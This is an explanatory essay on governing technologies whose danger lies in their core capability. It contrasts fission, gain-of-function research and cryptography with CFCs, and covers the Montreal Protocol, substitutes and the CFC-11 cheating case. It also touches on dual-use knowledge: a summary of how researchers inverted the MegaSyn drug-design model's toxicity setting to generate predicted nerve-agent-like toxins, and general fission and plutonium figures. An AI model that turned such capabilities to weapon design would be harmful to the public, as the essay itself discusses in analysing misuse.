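# Governing technologies whose danger is their core capability: fission, gain-of-function research and strong cryptography compared with chlorofluorocarbons

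## Two kinds of technological hazard and how to tell them apart

Governments deal with the harm from useful technologies in two broad ways. They get manufacturers to change the product so that the harm stops, or they leave the product as it is and control who may have it and what they may do with it. Their options depend on where the harm comes from. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that once cooled most refrigerators, damaged the ozone layer, but that damage was not part of how they cooled, and manufacturers could switch to other gases. Nuclear fission cannot be made safe by a similar change, because the energy that runs a power station is also the energy that destroys a city. Experiments that make pathogens spread more easily, and encryption too strong for the police to break, pose much the same problem.

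People now ask which kind of hazard artificial intelligence (AI) is because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, some AI capabilities that could help a person develop a biological weapon also help medical researchers. They already compare AI with fission, biology and cryptography. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the nuclear comparison as particularly common, and Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering largely because influential people wanted to borrow their rules. Chlorofluorocarbons are the obvious contrast to these technologies.

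### The terms

A by-product hazard comes from a side effect that people can remove while keeping the technology's useful function. The lead in old white paint poisoned children, but titanium white covers a wall just as well without lead. A core-capability hazard comes from the same capability that makes the technology valuable. A kitchen knife can cut fingers because it is sharp enough to cut food.

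Separability is how far people can reduce a technology's harm without losing its benefit. It is high for a tin of paint, low for a knife, and somewhere in between for a car. A catalytic converter removes most of the poison from a car's exhaust without affecting the journey. But the speed that gets the driver to work also kills pedestrians, so a lower speed limit makes pedestrians safer and the journey slower.

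A substitute is another product or method that does the same job with much less of the harm, as a digital thermometer does in place of a mercury one. A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or supplier that every user needs and that someone can monitor or withhold. Pharmacies, for example, are a chokepoint for prescription medicines.

Dual use is an older and much broader term for anything that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The term was originally narrower. The definition in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, an official summary of European Union law, is still based on civil and military purposes, and a contributor to *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the benign-or-malign sense to the years after 2001. Philosophers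 also disagree about what makes a thing dual-use. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, distinguishes people who locate it in the object, in the user's intention and in the social setting, and sides mostly with the last group. Hähnel also objects that a list of goods with some potential for harm could include knives and computers. That seems right, and it is why the term does little to distinguish one technology from another. It also doesn't indicate how hard it is to keep the good use without the bad one, which is usually the more important question for governments.

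### The test

A technology's hazard is a by-product if people could do the same job at a tolerable cost without the harm. If the only way to reduce the harm is to make the technology worse at its job, the hazard belongs to the core capability.

Whether a safer substitute exists depends on how the job is defined. A food processor with a locking lid can safely replace a knife for chopping onions, but cutting whatever happens to be on the table requires an exposed edge. Whether a substitute is "tolerable" is also a judgement, and the people who would pay for the switch may judge it differently from those who suffer the harm. The answer can also change over time, since chemists and engineers sometimes find the missing substitute later.

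MegaSyn, a machine-learning program that proposes new drug molecules, fails the test. It normally penalises molecules for predicted toxicity. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) recounts how, in 2021, two researchers swapped a 1 and a 0 in the settings so that the program rewarded toxicity instead. They ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which the program predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Drug designers need the toxicity predictions to avoid poisons, so removing them would make the program worse at designing medicines.

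The two kinds of hazard also differ in whether users want the dangerous property. Nobody who bought lead paint wanted the lead poisoning, so once a good substitute existed, the remaining dispute was about cost. But a would-be poisoner wants the capability that a safer MegaSyn would lack, and will look for the old version.

### An invented example

The invented numbers below illustrate why a substitute matters so much. Suppose a technology brings 100 units of benefit and 80 of harm, and both rise and fall in proportion to use.

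| What the government does | Benefit kept | Harm left | Cost of switching | Net | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | none |
| Brings in a substitute | 100 | 0 | 5 | 95 | +75 |
| Halves all use | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Bans the technology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Stops 90% of harmful use at a loss of 10% of the benefit | 90 | 8 | 0 | 82 | +62 |

The substitute costs 5 units and removes all 80 units of harm, for a net gain of 75. Without a substitute, halving all use prevents 40 units of harm but loses 50 of benefit, leaving the public 10 units worse off than if the government had done nothing. The selective rule prevents 72 units of harm and loses 10 of benefit, for a net gain of 62. That is fairly close to the substitute's gain, but the table leaves out the cost of enforcing the rule, which may be large.

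Anderljung and Hazell make the same comparison by multiplying two ratios. Their Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use, which in the invented case is 80/100, or 0.8. Their Targetedness Ratio is, in effect, the percentage cut in harm divided by the percentage cut in benefit. (One sentence in the paper inverts this, but the equation puts harm on top.) If the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it sacrifices in benefit. The product is 0.8 × 50/50 = 0.8 for halving all use and 0.8 × 90/10 = 7.2 for the selective rule.

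The ranking depends on the inputs. If the harm were 120 instead of 80, halving use would gain 10 and a ban would gain 20. Anderljung and Hazell agree that where misuse outweighs use, the bluntness of a restriction is "a blessing, not a curse". They add that a very large harm can justify spending heavily on a well-aimed control even when the technology's benefits are larger.

The selective rule's ratio of 9 is optimistic. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI tool for detecting machine-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a ratio of just under 3, and they doubt that this is good enough. A rule with the same error rates in the invented case would still gain about 12, but it would leave 59 of the 80 units of harm in place.

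When a dangerous technology has no substitute, governance depends on distinguishing harmful uses from legitimate ones before the harm happens. Regulators cannot see intentions, so they rely on things they can observe. They may consider the user, as when a shop checks a customer's age before selling a knife, or the purpose, as when a chemist has to apply for permission to see results on toxic compounds. They may also restrict use by place, as with hobby drones whose software makes them hover at the edge of a forbidden zone, or by quantity, as when a pharmacy may sell two packets of painkillers but not twenty. Each of these criteria is a proxy for intent, and a patient wrongdoer can often arrange to look ordinary.

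### The instruments that remain

A state can own the dangerous material or plant itself, so that it doesn't have to judge private users. It can license users and send inspectors to check that they do what they declared. It can limit supply at a chokepoint. It can attach conditions to funding where researchers depend on public money, and impose secrecy where the danger lies in knowledge, for instance through the patent secrecy orders that Anderljung and Hazell mention. States or scientists can also renounce a use altogether. Finally, a state can leave the capability unrestricted and defend against misuse by trying to reduce the harm or make it easier to punish.

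Several of these measures work much better on physical things than on information. Vermeer finds that effective governance tends to focus mainly on controlling and monitoring physical assets, and that rules for information are often necessary but not sufficient. Anderljung and Hazell similarly think that, for toxin design, screening orders at chemical synthesis companies probably matters more than restricting the software.

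The most dangerous technologies are not necessarily the easiest to control. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, led a team that scored emerging technologies in those fields for risk of misuse and for how well they would respond to governance. The governance score depended on a technology's maturity, the number of disciplines it draws on, whether it is mainly hardware or information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread. Michael Moodie, reviewing the results in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, reports that only one of 14 technologies, miniaturised devices for chemical production, scored high on both. He also asks whether another equally expert group would have given the same scores. That is a fair doubt, but many scores would have to change before high risk and easy control went together.

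Defence is attractive because it avoids the sorting problem. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that removing virology from an AI system might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease, whereas a society better able to withstand misuse could leave more of the knowledge in place. But defence may be weakest where people need it most. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, observes that biological and cyber attacks are generally easier to carry out than to defend against, and that threats of reprisal are less effective when nobody can identify the attacker.

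### Who draws the line

All of this assumes that regulators can find a line between harmful and harmless use. In the foreword to Tucker's book, Richard Danzig, a former senior US policymaker, treats the line as naturally present in some fields and absent in others. He writes that the nuclear weapons genie "stands alone", but describes the biological and chemical genies each as a conjoined twin that shares its vital organs with a good sibling.

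Historians of the nuclear age find that picture too simple. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay published at RWTH Aachen University, Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved opposing views of where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay. On this account, political, legal and technical negotiation sets such thresholds, not the technology itself. States also adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Tucker's book describes a similar case in chemistry, in which the insecticide Amiton became a military nerve agent only because a network of officials and private firms worked to turn it into one.

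When lines are negotiated, a test of separability partly reflects politics as well as physics. Daley describes an episode that shows both. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, which is Röhrlich's point. But the treaty that the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that called for intrusive inspection. Although other disagreements played a part, as Daley says, the negotiators settled on a line that they could easily monitor with their instruments.

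Technology still determines how hard each limit is to enforce. Missile silos are large and fixed, so other states can watch them from a distance. To check a fermenter, an inspector has to enter the facility and may see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons, which gives the owner good reason to refuse. Negotiators can agree to ban the misuse of either, but no agreement can make fermenters as easy to monitor as silos. Better instruments may someday narrow the gap.

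### What "worked" will mean

Vermeer defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of the existing controls. This definition is a little too narrow, because the order to halve all use in the invented example would do more harm than good even if everyone obeyed it. It is better to judge a control by how far the harmful use spread, how much of the benefit people kept, how long the control lasted, and what losses and expenses it caused, including lost trade, lost trust and inspectors' wages.

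The spread of harmful use is the hardest of these to credit to a control, because a weapon may stay rare simply because it is expensive or few people want it. How long a control lasted is easier to observe, and most controls weaken over time. Robert Rosner writes in the preface to Harris's volume that what is high precision today is run-of-the-mill tomorrow, and that a budget laptop now far outperforms the computers of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A chokepoint can lose its effect in the same way. A control that holds for fifteen years and then fails may still have been worthwhile, particularly if people spent those years preparing defences.

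## Chlorofluorocarbons: how a harmful chemical was replaced

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, are the standard example of a hazard that governments ended by getting manufacturers to switch to substitutes. Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In the late 1920s chemists at General Motors found that CFCs did the same job without that danger, and the chemical company DuPont sold them for decades as Freon. They were also fairly cheap to make, according to *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's involvement with CFCs (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Their use spread to spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of metal parts for electronics.

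A refrigerator cools by letting a liquid boil inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat, and then compressing the vapour so that it condenses outside and releases the heat. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, boils at about −30°C, which suits this cycle well. A refrigerant must also circulate for fifteen years or more without breaking down, corroding the pipes or catching fire. CFC-12 meets these requirements because its bonds are strong and it has no hydrogen to burn. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, attributes the commercial success of CFCs to their unusual combination of low toxicity and non-flammability.

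### How CFCs destroy ozone

The same inertness means that a leaked CFC molecule finds almost nothing to react with in the lower atmosphere, and rain does not wash it out. James Lovelock, a British scientist, built a detector that could pick up traces of CFCs, and his work in the early 1970s showed, as Maxwell and Briscoe recount, that almost everything released up to then was still in the air. Over some years, winds mix the gas up into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom, and two reactions follow:

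Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms combine into O₂ and release the chlorine. Because the chlorine is a catalyst and can start over, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it from the cycle. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed the theory in *Nature* in 1974. It was alarming from the start because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancers and cataracts.

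The chemistry over Antarctica is somewhat different and much faster. During the dark winter, reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds convert chlorine from fairly harmless compounds into reactive ones. When the sun returns, there are few free oxygen atoms to release the chlorine from ClO, but pairs of ClO molecules react with each other and release it instead. Scientists had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly, but the "hole" that a British team reported in 1985 was larger and had formed faster than they predicted.

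### The trouble with stability

CFCs are a less clear example of a by-product hazard than they first appear, because users wanted a stable gas and that stability let CFCs carry chlorine to the stratosphere. But a refrigerant does not have to persist in the open air to keep food cold, so the hazard was still a by-product rather than part of the core capability.

A refrigerant only has to be stable inside a sealed pipe. The lower atmosphere contains small amounts of hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of water that pulls hydrogen atoms off other molecules. A CFC has no hydrogen, so hydroxyl doesn't react with it. If chemists put some hydrogen into the molecule, hydroxyl reacts with it within years, and most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. This reaction doesn't happen inside a refrigerator. Cooling doesn't require chlorine either. It depends mainly on the boiling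 point and other thermal properties, and chemists can get suitable ones from carbon, fluorine and hydrogen alone.

Both changes have drawbacks. A molecule with too much hydrogen is flammable, and Falkner notes that chemists could often reduce the harm to ozone only by accepting more toxicity or a narrower range of uses. Producers therefore looked first at gases chemically similar to the existing ones. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen but keep some chlorine, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) have no chlorine.

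The table compares CFC-12 with a successor of each type and with one of the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) that are now replacing HFCs. Ozone-depletion potential is the ozone loss from a kilogram of the gas relative to that from a kilogram of CFC-11. The figures for the first two gases are the ones the ozone treaty uses. Warming potential is the warming from a kilogram of the gas over 100 years relative to that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The warming potentials and lifetimes come from the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

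| Gas | Contains | Lifetime in the atmosphere | Ozone-depletion potential | Warming potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | chlorine, fluorine | 102 years | 1.0 | 12,500 |
| HCFC-22 | hydrogen, chlorine, fluorine | 12 years | 0.055 | 1,960 |
| HFC-134a | hydrogen, fluorine | 14 years | 0 | 1,530 |
| HFO-1234yf | hydrogen, fluorine, a double bond | 12 days | 0 | below 1 |

HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in many refrigerators and car air conditioners, does no direct harm to ozone and causes about an eighth as much warming per kilogram. This is a very good result on the separability test, though HFC-134a still causes about 1,530 times as much warming as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 100 years.

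### Did substitutes exist in 1987?

People often say that the ozone problem was easy to solve because replacements already existed. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, quotes *The New York Times* saying so in 2002, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writing in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. If that is right, the treaty did little more than record a decision industry had already made.

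CFCs were fairly easy to replace in spray cans, where a pump or a different propellant worked at little cost. Johnson Wax, a large consumer-products company, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and the United States banned them in most sprays in 1978. These changes needed hardly any research, and by Dugoua's count they didn't prompt much.

The record on refrigeration is more mixed, and DuPont is central to it. In the 1970s the company had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It publicly questioned the science, warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also looked for alternatives, spending about $70 million on them in the second half of the decade, according to Falkner. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified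 several, but all were too toxic or too costly. After scientific reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimate of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

DuPont changed its position in 1986. That June, two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the atmospheric models with current growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also thought strict American regulation was coming anyway. In September, the company announced its support for international limits. It restarted its research programme that year, then spent over $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. It announced in March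 1988 that it would leave the CFC business altogether, days after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining and tied the Antarctic hole to CFCs.

Maxwell and Briscoe think money explains much of this. The loss of the American spray market had left the industry with more factories than it needed, and the price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for over a decade. Companies expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and expected fewer competitors to be able to make them. No customer would pay that while CFCs were on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. Customers could afford the increase because the refrigerant is a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost. If a $500 refrigerator held a dollar's worth of CFC-12, a tenfold price rise would add $9.

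According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont officials denied the popular claim that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. The dates support their denial. The basic patents were from around 1930 and American patents then lasted 17 years, so they had expired nearly four decades before 1986.

Falkner gives companies a larger role than Maxwell and Briscoe do, and extends it past the signing of the treaty. He calls their influence "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own search for substitutes, so they depended on a few chemical companies to tell them what was feasible and how soon. His account also suggests that the replacements were not ready. Producers did not set up a joint programme to test the candidates' toxicity until late 1987 and early 1988. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993.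 A year later DuPont, competing with the British company ICI, promised it by the end of 1990.

### What the treaty added

Dugoua made the first quantitative test of whether the treaty caused this burst of work. She took 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had named as the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counted how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned them before and after 1987. Because chemistry as a whole was growing, she compared these molecules with hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. She used software that sorts texts by topic to check that the two groups appeared in similar contexts.

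Mentions of the 14 molecules were few and roughly flat until 1987, then climbed. Relative to the comparison group, patents rose by about 400%, to five times their earlier level, and articles rose by about 500%. The difference becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, about the delay one would expect between starting research and publishing it. Dugoua also tried a synthetic control, a weighted blend of comparison molecules that tracks the substitutes' record before the treaty, and found smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but it is large under both methods. Dugoua checks the lower patent figure against an estimate that capping CFC output would raise prices by 500–1,000%. This implies roughly 0.14–0.27% more patents for each 1% increase in price, broadly in line with what other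 economists have found for energy prices.

She then tests two other explanations. The first is that companies already had the inventions and hid them until the treaty made them valuable. If so, patent filings should have jumped right after the signing, but they rose gradually. Several rivals were also working on similar chemistry, so any company that delayed filing risked losing the patent. The second is that worried consumers drove the research, but patents rose about as much for substitutes that never appear in consumer goods.

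The comparison is imperfect because Congress also regulated the other molecules, putting 189 hazardous air pollutants under strict new rules in 1990. That could have raised or lowered the number of patents mentioning them. Timing is a bigger problem. DuPont restarted its research in 1986, before there was a treaty, partly because it feared domestic regulation. Patents filed in 1989 were probably motivated by that fear and the discovery of the ozone hole as well as by the treaty. The safest reading is that companies did the work once they believed binding limits were coming, and that they believed this mainly because of the treaty.

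Chemists had known the substitute molecules on paper for decades, but they did not yet know enough about how toxic the candidates were, how they behaved under pressure or how to make them by the tonne. Refrigerator makers also had to make changes, such as switching to new oils, because HFC-134a does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated CFC-12 compressors. Dugoua describes the 1987 cost curve for cutting CFCs as low and flat at first, because recycling and plugging leaks were cheap, then steeper and much less certain. DuPont's $70 million from the 1970s hardly shows in the patent counts.

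### How the treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so officials can do most of the counting at factories and ports, without tracking what households use. Control at the factories was workable because there were few producers. Thirteen companies founded the joint testing programmes, and the membership later reached seventeen. Within a group, the treaty weights each gas by its ozone-depletion potential, and countries can start with whichever cuts are cheapest.

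The first targets were modest, calling for CFC production and consumption to be halved by 1998. Governments tightened them as substitutes became available. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries and added HCFCs to the list of controlled substances. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

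Dugoua uses this sequence to answer a result from Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties. Barrett showed in 1994 that in standard models countries only sign environmental agreements that cost them little, which suggests that such agreements hardly change anything. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 targets were close to what industry thought it could manage. But the targets were binding, so companies had to do the research, which made the next round of cuts cheaper. Governments could then agree in 1990 to limits they would have refused in 1987.

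Limits on members alone would have encouraged companies to move production abroad. The treaty therefore restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, first in the chemicals and then in goods containing them. It also threatened to restrict trade in goods made using the chemicals. A country that refused to join would lose its foreign suppliers of CFCs and many of its customers for refrigerators. Barrett credits these measures with solving the enforcement problem.

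The threat of trade measures was not enough to bring in poorer countries. China and India held back until the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for the switch, and both joined soon afterwards. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that the Fund works through United Nations agencies and the World Bank. The Fund is still running, and according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. Every country has joined the Protocol, but the effects of the trade measures and the Fund are hard to separate because nearly every government faced both.

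### Where substitutes were late

The exemptions are a useful test of whether substitution set the pace of the phase-out. The same parties, trade rules and enforcement applied to all uses, yet some uses ended decades before others.

Spray cans were among the first products to stop using CFCs. Many electronics companies also moved quickly once engineers found they could clean circuit boards with water-based products, or solder them in a way that needed no cleaning. Asthma inhalers took much longer. The propellant goes into the patient's lungs, so a new one needs years of safety trials, and the treaty allowed CFCs for "essential uses" with no feasible alternative. The first American inhaler with an HFC propellant came out in 1996, but regulators let the common CFC version stay on sale until the end of 2008 and a few others until 2013. Patients then paid more because cheap generic inhalers disappeared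 and the replacements were under patent.

Halons, which are bromine-containing relatives of CFCs, put out fires without damaging what they touch. In an apparent exception to the pattern, developed countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production, even though aircraft makers had no good replacement. They could do this because existing extinguishers held a large stock of halon that owners could recover for the few uses that needed it.

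Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Developed countries were to phase it out by 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. The United States obtained an exemption for that year covering more than a third of its original consumption, and California's strawberry growers were among the main beneficiaries. The growers said that nothing else worked as well, which was probably true for some fields, but they were also a well-organised lobby. A lack of alternatives leads to exemptions, and exemptions in turn weaken the incentive to look for alternatives, so the length of an exemption is an imperfect measure of technical difficulty. Still, uses were phased out in roughly the order one would predict from the availability of substitutes, and no government, for instance, asked asthma patients to go without inhalers to protect the ozone layer.

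### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The replacements solved the ozone problem but added to global warming. HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year as they replaced CFCs and HCFCs and as more people bought air conditioners.

Falkner records that scientists had warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable, and that companies and officials in North America and Europe largely ignored the possibility that both HCFCs and HFCs would need regulation later. They wanted something similar to CFCs that was available quickly, which suited the chemical companies because they knew how to make such molecules. Some uses had other options. In 1993 an East German refrigerator maker, working with Greenpeace, began selling models that ran on ordinary hydrocarbons, which are cheap and cause very little warming. Hydrocarbons are flammable, but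 a household refrigerator needs only a small amount, and they are now standard in much of the world. Even so, adopting HFCs first was not obviously a mistake. HFC-134a was much better than CFC-12 for both the climate and the ozone layer, and waiting for something better would have meant more years of CFCs.

In 2016 the parties met in Kigali and extended the Protocol to HFCs, although these do not deplete ozone. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) lists the required cuts as 85% by 2036 for developed countries, and either 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 for developing ones. Of the 198 parties, 175 have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, to the equivalent of 4.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.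 The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Governments agreed to reduce HFCs rather than eliminate them, which leaves room for uses that still lack alternatives. These include medical inhalers and fire suppression in aircraft, which were also difficult cases nearly forty years ago, when governments first agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.

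HFC-23, an exceptionally strong greenhouse gas, is mostly an unwanted byproduct of making HCFC-22. The amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable, but measurements of the air imply larger emissions than countries report, and nobody has explained the discrepancy. The November 2026 meeting responded fairly mildly, asking for more scientific analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

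### The CFC-11 episode

An earlier discrepancy of this kind was caused by cheating. CFC-11 was the usual gas for blowing insulating foam, and production for such uses should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast as in the decade before. Old foam and equipment leak CFC-11, but the leaks should decrease as the remaining stock shrinks. The team calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

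Air measurements also indicated where the emissions were coming from. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell together with other industrial gases that blow in from eastern Asia. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from two stations much closer to the region, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, where readings jump when the wind comes from a polluting area. They traced the air back to its source with weather models and found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had approached Chinese foam makers, and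 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which they said was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

China stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions were back to about their level before the rise. The violators wanted cheap foam and gained nothing from ozone depletion, so once enforcement made CFC-11 risky to use, they could switch to a legal blowing agent and keep making foam.

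The episode is encouraging for detection, because scientists found an illegal trade from thousands of kilometres away without entering a factory. But it took them about six years, they were lucky to have two stations downwind, and they never located the rest of the increase. Large parts of the world, particularly in the Global South, have no station near enough to detect a similar trade. In November 2026 the parties discussed adding stations but could not agree on how to run them.

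### The ozone layer in 2026

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the full 2022 edition projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the new edition is already out, and the main report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

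The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), a press release from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. The cause was an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the pole. NOAA and NASA scientists said the hole would have been even larger without the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals, and the ozone layer remains on track to recover later this century. Levels of those chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

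The Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but that figure excludes feedstocks, the chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals. The treaty exempts them because experts in the 1990s thought that only about 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, find that both assumptions were wrong. They put typical leakage at 3.6%, and feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Part of the growth comes from plastics for electric-car batteries, and part comes from HFOs, the newest substitutes, because factories make several of them from carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting substance.

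Reimann and colleagues estimate how much this leakage delays recovery by calculating when chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere will return to their 1980 level. They estimate 2066 with leakage at 0.5% and 2073 at present rates. (These dates are for the chemicals, not ozone itself, so they are not directly comparable with the assessment's.) Seven years is a modest delay for a recovery that takes most of a century, and a well-run plant can keep leakage much closer to the 0.5% previously assumed. Cutting leaks of carbon tetrachloride would help the most.

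## Nuclear fission, 1945 to 1949: the plan for international ownership

Chemists could replace CFCs because refrigerators work without chlorine, but nuclear power stations and atomic bombs both depend on fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In early 1946 a small group of American advisers looked for a way to have the power stations without the bombs. They concluded that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the industry, and their plan became the starting point for the first negotiations on controlling nuclear weapons. Those negotiations had failed by the end of 1949.

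### The chain reaction

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element with the same chemistry but different weights. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron (an uncharged particle) hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei.

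Whether the reaction continues depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs at a steady rate if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1, with a single fission leading to kⁿ fissions in the nth generation.

Reactor operators keep k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, at 1 by moving rods that absorb neutrons. Bomb designers want k as far above 1 as possible until the material blows itself apart. If k is 2 and each generation of fissions takes a hundred-millionth of a second, 80 generations take less than a millionth of a second and split about a kilogram of uranium. That releases roughly as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. A large nuclear power station takes about eight hours to get the same energy from a kilogram.

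A power reactor cannot explode the way a nuclear bomb does. Its fuel usually contains too much uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, and most reactors rely on neutrons that move too slowly for a nuclear explosion. But reactors and bombs can use the same materials, and the same plants can make them.

One way to make bomb material is to enrich uranium, which raises its share of uranium-235. Chemistry cannot separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, so the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used the slight difference in their weights. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. The other way is to make plutonium. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which also sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from used fuel. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.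 A large modern power reactor makes roughly 200 kg a year, though it is less suitable for weapons.

### Why inspection was not enough

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed the next month. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, led the committee's panel of five consultants, which also included three company executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The panel's report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

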